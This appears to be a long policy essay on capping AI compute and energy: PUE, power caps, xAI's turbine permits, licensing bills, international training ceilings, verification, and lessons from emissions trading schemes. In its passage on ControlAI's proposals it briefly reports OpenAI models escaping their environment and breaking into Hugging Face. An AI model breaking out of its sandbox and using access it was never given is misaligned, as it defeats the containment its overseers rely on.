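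A site can improve its PUE while using more electricity. For example, a site whose servers use 10 MW and whose cooling uses 5 MW has a PUE of 1.5. If the owner doubles the server load to 20 MW and installs better cooling that uses 4 MW, the PUE falls to 1.2, but total power rises from 15 MW to 24 MW. Google's average PUE likewise fell from about 1.10 in 2020 to 1.09 in 2024, while its data centres' electricity use more than doubled.

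The ratio can also get worse when a site saves energy. If the first site replaced its servers with ones that needed only 8 MW and left the cooling alone, its total would drop to 13 MW but its PUE would rise to 1.63. An operator can lower the figure by letting the rooms run warmer, which makes the fans inside the servers work harder. Those fans count as computing equipment, so some of the energy used for cooling moves from the overhead to the computing load in the denominator.

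Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is still useful for its original purpose of showing how much energy a building wastes on cooling and power conversion. It doesn't measure how much computing the site does, so it is close to useless as a limit on AI.

### What a meter cannot show

A data centre drawing 100 MW might be training one large model, answering questions for millions of people or streaming films, and its monthly energy use would be the same in each case. A cap on total energy therefore restricts a hospital's records system as well as a frontier training run. Inspectors may still be able to find hidden training from finer patterns in the power draw.

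A grid operator's meter also misses power that a company generates on its own site. On-site generation is becoming more common, partly because of efforts to protect household bills. At a White House event in March 2026, technology companies promised to pay for the electricity their data centres use, including by generating it themselves. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised 1.2 gigawatts for one site, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Generating power this way spares households the cost but exposes people living near the generators to exhaust.

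An owner can also divide one project among several companies or plots, each below the limit. To prevent this, the federal moratorium bill would treat connected sites under common control as a single data centre. It would also let the Energy Department inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Two unconnected sites of 19 MW each would still fall below the 20 MW threshold, though the vaguer test of AI "at scale" might cover them.

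### xAI's gas turbines

The longest dispute over on-site power concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and installed 35 gas turbines there without air permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Officials said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. A lawyer at the Law Center, which opposes the project, replied that the turbines had no such exemption and that more than 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025). The county approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, and a local board later upheld that permit by six votes to one (Tri-State Defender).

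xAI then built a second plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2 in Memphis. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines wouldn't need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

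The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Mississippi. According to the complaint, there are at least 27 turbines, which can generate at least 495 MW and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). At full output, they could supply enough energy for a 10^26 FLOP training run on H100s every eight days.

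By then the federal government had tightened the definition of "temporary". In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stated in its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) that it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources. It set lighter requirements for turbines that stay at one location for up to 24 months. An operator can't extend that period by replacing one temporary turbine with another or by moving a turbine within the site. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status from the first day, so the operator can face penalties for the whole period.

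These provisions are a good model for any limit that depends on time, but a developer could complete several large training runs before the 24 months ended. The EPA is also considering whether to regulate portable turbines as "nonroad engines". Manufacturers would then have to certify the turbines, but the sites that use them would no longer need permits for their emissions.

Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for xAI's Southaven power plant in March 2026. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites the company's application, according to which the turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Meanwhile, the number of temporary turbines grew from 18 to 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice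 Department and Mississippi's governor asked the federal court to end the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI.

On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court. The lawsuit continues, and no court has yet decided whether xAI owes penalties. Eleven days after the ruling, the state board finished a hearing on the 41 permanent turbines and upheld their permit (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

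It is hard to say whether xAI chose trailer-mounted turbines to exploit the exemption. A turbine pollutes as much on a trailer as on a concrete base, so the exemption had nothing to do with the harm. But trailer-mounted turbines are also the quickest kind to install, and a company in a hurry might have chosen them anyway. xAI also had the regulator's agreement. The larger problem was that officials who wanted the project could decide what counted as mobile, and it took a private lawsuit to challenge them. A power cap would depend on similar officials making judgements of this kind.

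### Just under the limit

Air-pollution law gives site owners a well-established way to stay below a threshold. A site's "potential to emit" is the amount its equipment could release in a year, and if that is high enough, the site is a "major source" with much heavier duties. The federal threshold is usually 100 tons a year for an operating permit and is 250 tons for some construction permits. An owner can keep a site below the threshold by accepting a binding limit on operating hours or emissions, which makes it a "synthetic minor" source.

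Data-centre operators often accept a limit on the running hours of their diesel backup generators. For example, 40 generators of 3 MW each, emitting 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, would reach 100 tons after about 118 hours at full power. If the owner accepts a limit of 100 hours a year, potential emissions fall to 85 tons. The limit does reduce the possible pollution if somebody checks the hours.

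xAI's Memphis permit also comes in below the line. *Primary documents*, an anonymous website that quotes from the permit file, gives potential emissions of 87.14 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for the 15 turbines, or 5.8 tons each. The NAACP's estimate for Southaven works out at about 63 tons each. The gap suggests that effective pollution controls, and not just careful arithmetic, kept the Memphis figure low. But the county treated the project as new construction, although temporary turbines had already been running there. Adding their emissions to the same total could have produced a very different number.

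Projects also cluster just below megawatt thresholds. In California, the state energy commission must approve thermal power plants of 50 MW or more, but can exempt those up to 100 MW from its full review. It counts a data centre's backup generators as a power plant. The developers of two Silicon Valley data centres, Laurelwood and Great Oaks South, each applied for the exemption with a 99 MW project. The commission measures a project's size by the most power the data centre could use, so the generators can have a much larger combined capacity.

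Two projects are too few to show how common this is, and 99 MW may have been close to what the developers wanted anyway. A site held to 99 MW can do more computing each time its owner installs more efficient chips. It can power about 70,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 41 days. With hardware 2.5 times as efficient, the same run could take about 16 days, and the owner would still report 99 MW.

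## Licences and international ceilings for training runs

A developer that applies for a licence has to tell the government what it plans to train, which officials cannot learn from an electricity meter. It then has to wait for an answer, unlike a company crossing a threshold that requires no licence. Officials can refuse the licence, attach conditions or withdraw it later.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would first have to explain how it would control the risks and shut the system down. Data centres and cloud companies with more than 10^17 FLOP/s of computing capacity (about 100 H100s) would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A company building on a licensed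 model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the changes made the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover very small sites. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the licence would mainly help the regulator learn who is renting chips.

ControlAI's regulator could also prohibit certain capabilities at any level of compute. One prohibition covers models that can escape their assigned environment, and would have applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Another covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. This second prohibition looks unworkable as worded, because it seems to include distillation and AI-written training data, which developers use routinely.

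### Licensing proposals in Washington

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery said Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not adopt it, and President Biden's executive order in October imposed reporting duties instead of licensing. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also did not pass.

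In 2026 the executive branch came close to licensing AI models without a new law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the government cleared a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. But such a system governs release rather than training, so by the time officials object, the company has already trained the model and may be using it internally.

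Several proposals in Congress would also act late. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has since published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

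The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September, would require permission much earlier. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI and would have to give it complete access to their data centres and digital systems. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Supporters will have to reintroduce this bill too in January, and it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it.

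### Discretion and capture

Under that bill, the head of the new department would decide what counts as advanced AI and could change the definition as the technology improved. The department could therefore update an outdated definition much faster than a legislature can. But one official would also have great power over individual companies.

The Center for American Progress worries about this power even while it is informal. Without public criteria, an administration could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's, or demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the export controls. The Center accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but outsiders have no good way to judge because the administration has kept its framework secret.

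Supporters of licensing would answer this objection with legal limits on officials. The think tank wants compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, and the Senate draft already includes court review. Court review is less useful when officials delay a decision than when they refuse a licence, because a developer can lose its lead within a few months. A licensing law would therefore also need deadlines for decisions.

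The opposite worry is capture, where the regulator ends up serving the companies it licenses. Critics of Altman's testimony suspected him of asking for a barrier against smaller rivals. Large companies can spread the cost of an application over more sales, and they employ many of the experts a new agency would need. Proponents reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. This argument is reasonable for a licence starting at 10^26 FLOP, but weaker for ControlAI's threshold of 10^25, since many start-ups can raise the money for such a run, which costs about $7 million.

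Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gives another reply in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In the section "How to not build AGI", he observes that AI companies often say they favour regulation but nearly always oppose any particular rule, as most did with California's SB 1047. But that bill did not create a training licence, and a company might oppose new safety duties yet welcome a licence it helped to design. The informal system of 2026 is slightly better evidence. So far it has delayed two of the leading companies, which would be surprising if they had captured it.

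### Ceilings a thousandfold apart

A national regulator can't stop a developer from training a model in another country, so several groups have drafted international agreements that would ban the largest runs everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "pause button" made of chip controls in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues set out a third plan in *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre details a fourth in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. The table draws on these documents and on a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

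| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Lighter control from (FLOP) | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, approval and monitoring | No cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | Processing speed: ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence from 10^17 |
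| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25, registration | No model may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s; remote permission for clusters from 10^18 |

Two entries need a qualification. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as their ban. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's 10^25 as a licence, but Aguirre would only require a run of that size to be entered in a government database. He would require approval before training only for models that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

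At Heim and Koessler's price for rented computing, a training run at the lowest ceiling would cost $700,000 and one at the highest would cost $700 million. The ceilings differ this much mainly because they are meant to prevent different things.

Scher and colleagues want to stop development well short of danger, for decades if necessary. They argue that the ceiling should be set low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. They also want to prevent such a model from existing, because otherwise inspectors would have to control every chip that could run it. Their ceiling is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which they put at about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Enforcing such a low ceiling would require many universities and medium-sized companies to move their chips into monitored sites, because the monitoring threshold of sixteen H100s is about $500,000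 of hardware.

Aguirre wants the ceiling to prevent only runaway progress to superintelligence, and would manage less powerful systems through licences and strict liability. In 2025 a run of 10^27 FLOP was larger than any he knew of, so the ban would have had little effect on companies at first. He also expects only a few large companies to need supervision. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society "unless it is quite low".

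How low a ceiling should be depends on how dangerous today's models are. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow all of these, probably even on Aguirre's stricter count, which includes the compute used to train any teacher model. Someone who thinks the next few generations of models could be catastrophic needs a much lower ceiling.

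Miotti's 2023 draft treaty with Akash Wasil would have banned training above 10^24 FLOP and regulated it from 10^21. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the 10^21 figure as an example of treaty proposals going lower than existing laws. Better training methods cannot explain his later move to 10^27, since they are a reason to lower a ceiling. *Taking control* (2023), which describes the same tiered design, says that the international agency would have to update the ceiling as training methods improve.

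A ceiling below the frontier also creates a new form of the capture problem. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, many of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. No newcomer could legally train a competitor, so the companies that own those models would keep their advantage while the ban lasted. Open-weight models would reduce that advantage a little.

### How inspectors would check a ban

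Verification would begin with a register in which governments declare the AI chips on their territory and manufacturers record each new chip's path from the factory to the building where it is installed. This is practical because so few companies make advanced chips, but no worldwide register exists. Epoch AI's public catalogue comes closest. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but the sites it has located hold only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

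Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. Scher and colleagues propose giving them continuous physical access at first. Cameras would monitor the equipment, and instruments outside the chips would measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job to check whether the result matched. They could switch off any hardware whose use they could not verify.

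Some of the simpler tools already work. Inspectors could check cloud companies' billing records and use software that recognises AI training from power and network patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such software is 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. However, researchers measured that accuracy on customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion.

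Governments would start the search for undeclared sites with satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

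People may reveal a secret training run that monitoring instruments miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice where they work and for inspectors to interview many of them. A large secret project would also need builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. Many countries have whistleblower laws, but no treaty body yet offers protection or rewards for reporting a secret training run.

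**Controls inside the chip.** The most ambitious methods would make the hardware enforce the limit. Under offline licensing, a chip can perform a set number of operations before it stops or slows down sharply. The owner then needs a new licence code, signed with the regulator's secret key, which can be delivered on a memory stick if the site has no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features it can unlock in a similar way. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that a software update could bring a version to existing AI chips within a year, but that it would offer weak protection against tampering.

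A stronger version would build the meter into the chip itself. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. No working prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of the world's chips had the feature. It concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, and that a realistic goal is hardware that shows tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

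### When the needed compute falls

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner hidden sites become too small to find. If a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, a secret project training for six months at 40% of peak speed would need about 16,000 H100-equivalents in one place. The table shows how long it would take for smaller sites to be enough, at two rates of algorithmic progress.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | What an outsider could see | Enough if progress is threefold a year | Enough if sixfold |
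|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites | In 5 months | In 3 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | In 2.5 years | In 1.5 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | In 4.6 years | In 2.8 years |

Newer chips also give off less heat for the same work, so the real sites would be harder to spot than these. And a developer can divide training among several small sites.

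The best countermeasures therefore do not depend on the size of the building. If the register tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors only have to search for chips made before the treaty, which matter less as they age. This is a strong reason to start the register early, even if governments haven't agreed on a ceiling. The register would have to work much better than today's export controls, which smugglers regularly evade.

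Regulators can also add up computing across sites. Cloud companies could count the chip-hours each customer uses and alert the regulator at set fractions of the threshold, without seeing any code. But no one yet combines the totals from different companies. Secure chips might eventually do this with "receipts". Each chip would attach a record of the operations behind every intermediate result, and the next chip would add its own, so the finished model would carry a total of all the operations, wherever they took place.

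Some other controls are becoming less useful, including limits on the speed of connections between chips, which were meant to prevent large training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

Someone also has to lower the ceiling as methods improve. Miotti and Wasil's treaty provides for a yearly review, which may be too slow if methods improve sixfold a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead lower the ceiling whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than the previous record. This seems better, though it would give developers a reason to hide their most efficient results. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods so that the ceiling would not have to fall as fast.

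### Secret state projects and stored compute

A government can hide a project better than a company can because it can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, control its electricity records and punish whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be hard to hide.

A low ceiling offers a larger safety margin, but cheating on it takes much less hardware. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. A site with 100,000 would reach 10^27 in less than ten months.

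*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* makes a more political criticism of *A Narrow Path*, arguing that the plan would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. Scher and colleagues try to avoid relying on trust. Their agreement protects each country's right to gather its own intelligence, and it allows sanctions and eventually more forceful action against a violator. They admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement themselves.

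A country might also break the agreement openly, using chips that inspectors have counted. A data centre that runs models for users under supervision can switch to training once the inspectors have left. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one run at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. A tenth of them would need five months. No one could coordinate 2 million scattered chips that well, but other governments might still have only months to respond.

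Stockpiled chips also create a risk when a ceiling ends lawfully. The largest training runs have been growing fourfold a year. If companies kept buying chips at that pace through a three-year ban, they could then start runs 64 times as large as before, using any better methods they had found in the meantime. Regulators would face a sudden jump in capability, and nobody would have experience with intermediate models. The figure of 64 is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large runs.

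The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues both limit chip production, which would slow the build-up. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the agreement easier to accept, and instead rely on strong verification and the threat of enforcement. A coalition could also raise the ceiling in small steps when the ban ended, but governments would have to keep enforcing a limit just when the pressure to abandon it was greatest.

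## Emissions trading and its copies for AI computing

Under a licensing law, officials decide who may train a large model. A tradable permit scheme, also called cap and trade, sets only the total amount allowed and leaves that choice to a market. Governments have used such schemes against air pollution for more than 30 years, so there is a long record of which ones people evaded.

Suppose two power plants, A and B, each emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tons to 140. It gives each plant 70 permits, each covering one ton. Plant A can cut its emissions for $100 a ton, and plant B for $400.

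| | No trading | Trading at $250 a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | Cuts 30 tons for $3,000 | Cuts 60 tons for $6,000, sells 30 permits for $7,500 |
| Plant B | Cuts 30 tons for $12,000 | Cuts nothing, buys 30 permits for $7,500 |
| Total cost of the cuts | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Total emissions | 140 tons | 140 tons |

Each plant is $4,500 better off with trading, and the air is just as clean. Trading works only if somebody measures the tons reliably and a ton from plant A does as much harm as a ton from plant B.

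### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Congress created the first large emissions trading scheme in 1990 to reduce acid rain, which comes mainly from sulphur dioxide in the smoke of coal-fired power plants. It started with the 263 most polluting generating units in 1995. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' SO2 emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Plants could save unused permits for later years, so emissions could legally stay above the cap for a while. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

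Compliance was nearly 100%. Monitors in the smokestacks measured the gas continuously, so a plant could lower its recorded emissions only by emitting less or tampering with the equipment. If a monitor broke, the plant had to fill the gap with deliberately high estimates, which used up its permits faster. The law set a fine of $2,000 for every ton without a permit, and officials didn't have to prove intent or negotiate the amount. Permits cost $273 at the government's 2004 auction, so the fine was about seven times the price of a permit. Power stations are also large, have known owners and can't move.

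Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions cuts to railway deregulation rather than the cap, because deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants further east. Congress had hoped to restore lakes and forests, but these recovered slowly. The main benefit was to human health, because the cuts reduced fine particles in the air. The health benefits were worth at least $50 billion a year, while the programme cost at most $2 billion a year.

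The US sulfur dioxide trading scheme was hard to tighten because Congress hadn't let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) change the cap. Once the danger of fine particles was clear, the agency tried to get around this by making plants in many eastern states give up three permits for each ton they emitted. A federal court threw out that rule in July 2008, and the permit price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules limited trading between states and forced plants to cut emissions in other ways, so hardly anyone needed the permits, which sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

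### Europe's surplus permits

The European Union launched its carbon dioxide market in 2005 without reliable emissions figures for each plant. National governments relied heavily on companies' own forecasts when they handed out permits for the first phase, which ran until the end of 2007. In April 2006, the first verified figures showed that companies had received about 4% more permits than they needed for 2005. The price of a permit roughly halved within days, from about €30. Companies couldn't carry these permits over into 2008, so by late 2007 a permit cost a few cents. In the two-plant example, this is like issuing 210 permits for 200 tons of emissions, which leaves no reason to pay for a permit because neither plant has to cut its emissions.

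The market also attracted criminals. A trader could buy permits from another EU country without paying value-added tax, sell them at home with the tax added, and disappear with the tax. In December 2009 the police agency Europol estimated that this fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months. Governments largely stopped the fraud by making the buyer account for the tax instead of the seller. In January 2011 the European Commission suspended part of the market because hackers had stolen about 2 million permits from national registries. Neither crime raised the cap, because a stolen permit still covers only one tonne.

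A much larger surplus built up after the 2008 recession, when factories produced less and companies imported about a billion credits from projects abroad. By 2013 there were around 2 billion spare permits, and the price had dropped below €5. In 2019 the EU introduced a reserve that withholds permits from auction when the surplus is too large, and it has since cancelled many of them.

Christoph treats the tightened system as a success and reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. The recession and subsidies for wind and solar power contributed to that fall, so the figure overstates what the market achieved.

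### The waterbed effect and leakage

A fixed cap can cancel out other efforts to reduce the same emissions. Suppose plant B's city pays the plant to cut its emissions by 20 tons by replacing some coal power with solar panels. Plant B then needs to buy 10 permits instead of 30. Plant A keeps the other 20 and emits 20 tons more, so the total is still 140 tons. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

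The European reserve weakens the effect. When the surplus of permits was large, the reserve withdrew 24% of it each year. At that rate, if the permits freed by closing a coal plant stayed unused, the reserve would take in about 75% of them over five years (1 − 0.76^5). It would take in fewer if other companies used them first or if the total surplus fell below the level that triggers withdrawals.

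Leakage is a different problem, in which emissions move outside the cap. A group of north-eastern American states caps carbon dioxide from power plants, but their grid also carries electricity from states without a cap. In *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff used generation and transmission data and found that output fell at coal plants inside the capped region and rose at gas plants in surrounding areas.

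A typical coal plant emits about 0.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas plant about 0.35. If a megawatt-hour moves from a coal plant inside the capped region to a gas plant outside it, the region's recorded emissions fall by 0.92 tonnes, but total emissions fall by only 0.57. The policy still helps in this case because the outside power is cleaner.

### HFC-23 and paying for cuts

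Many of the credits European companies imported came from the Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto Protocol set up so that rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. One credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project has prevented. Calculating that reduction requires comparing a factory's measured emissions with what it would have emitted without the project, which nobody can measure.

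Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide. Those in developing countries used to release it into the air. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, a working paper by Michael Wara (2006), examined the payments for destroying HFC-23 and other gases and found that buyers were paying 10 to 100 times what most of the emission cuts cost.

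His later article, *The CDM* (2008), gives the arithmetic for one kilogram of refrigerant. At a typical waste rate of 3%, and with each kilogram of HFC-23 counting as 11,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide, a factory earns

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 kg, or 0.351 credits.

At €10 a credit, that is worth €3.51. Destroying the waste gas cost about €0.09, and the refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60. The credits were worth more than twice as much as the refrigerant, so a factory could profit from making refrigerant even if nobody bought it.

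The United Nations board that ran the mechanism had seen this danger, so it admitted only existing factories and, in most cases, capped their credits based on their output in the years up to 2004. It also credited waste only up to 3% of output, although the chemical company DuPont had kept waste to 1.3% at its American plant and wanted the board to use that figure.

Wara noticed that the factories' average reported waste rate was 2.99%. This is weak evidence of bunching. The board had chosen 3% because it was roughly the average in developing countries, and individual factories' rates varied widely around it. Wara's output figures are more suspicious. Participating factories increased production by about 50% in the years that would determine their credits, while analysts had predicted 33%. He couldn't rule out that they were simply meeting demand.

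Stronger evidence came from comparing the same factories with and without credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Lambert Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. EIA (2010), a report from an environmental campaign group, describes several factories whose yearly output was lower or more variable before they could earn credits, and then matched the amount eligible for them.

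Schneider and Anja Kollmuss then found the same behaviour in Russia, under a related scheme called Joint Implementation. At one factory, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the factory could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Demand can't explain the increase in waste, because useful output didn't rise to match. Schneider estimated that the Russian factories received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

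As a safeguard, Joint Implementation required a country that sold a credit to cancel one of its own national permits, so a false credit would have left it with more emissions to cut at home. But about 95% of the credits came from countries with large surpluses of permits, which could cancel some without making further cuts. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judge that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent additional cuts.

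Regulators acted slowly. China taxed the income from HFC-23 credits at 65% instead of requiring factories to destroy the gas. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group that had asked for the review, the UN board suspended its crediting method in 2010 after an expert panel confirmed major loopholes. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies from using these credits in the EU market from 2013. The board's revised method gives credits for waste gas only up to 1% of output. Even DuPont's plant produced more waste than that, so no factory could earn extra credits by running its process badly.

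In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) studied 12 factories in China and Mexico. They accept that the rules encouraged factories to inflate their figures. But each factory's maximum credits stayed fixed while its output would probably have grown, so it also destroyed a lot of gas without being paid for it. They conclude that the two effects on emissions nearly cancelled out.

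This conclusion depends heavily on how much the factories would have grown. Two of the study's three scenarios apply a forecast for the whole developing world to each factory, although some of that growth would have come from new factories that couldn't join. In the highest scenario, a factory's waste nearly triples in 11 years. Still, the general point that a strict baseline can offset some gaming seems right.

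### A cap on inference that grows with use

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's energy use and help small companies compete, and are less concerned with dangerous models. They would leave training alone and issue permits for the power that companies use to answer customers. The formula comes from the free permits that existing carbon markets give to industry:

permits = output × benchmark × company factor.

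A steelmaker's output is measured in tonnes of steel, and its benchmark is the carbon dioxide an efficient producer emits per tonne. An AI company's output would be the number of operations it runs, and its benchmark would be the power an efficient company needs per operation. The regulator could adjust the company factor, for example to reward clean energy. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later.

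The paper includes a proof that companies would run fewer operations under this scheme. A company in the model gains less and less from extra computing, at a rate that depends on a number k. It pays a for each operation and can sell the permits for an unused operation for b. Without the scheme, it runs

(k/a)^(1/(k+1))

operations. With the scheme, each operation also costs it a permit that it could have sold, so a + b replaces a. If k is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, its use falls from 10 units to 5.

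But the proof treats the company's supply of permits as fixed, while the formula gives more permits to a company that runs more operations. If the company takes this into account, the result changes. Let E be the power it needs per operation, divided by the benchmark, and let the company factor be 1. Each extra operation uses permits worth b and later earns the company permits worth b/E, so its real cost is

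a + b − b/E.

| Power per operation (E) | Use without the scheme | Use if permits are fixed | Use if permits follow output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (efficient) | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.0 (at the benchmark) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.25 (inefficient) | 10 | 5 | 7.9 |

In the table, which holds the permit price constant as a real market would not, a company at the benchmark doesn't cut its computing and an efficient one doubles it. The scheme is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap. It would still reward companies for buying better chips, which is part of what Bornstein and Bedi want.

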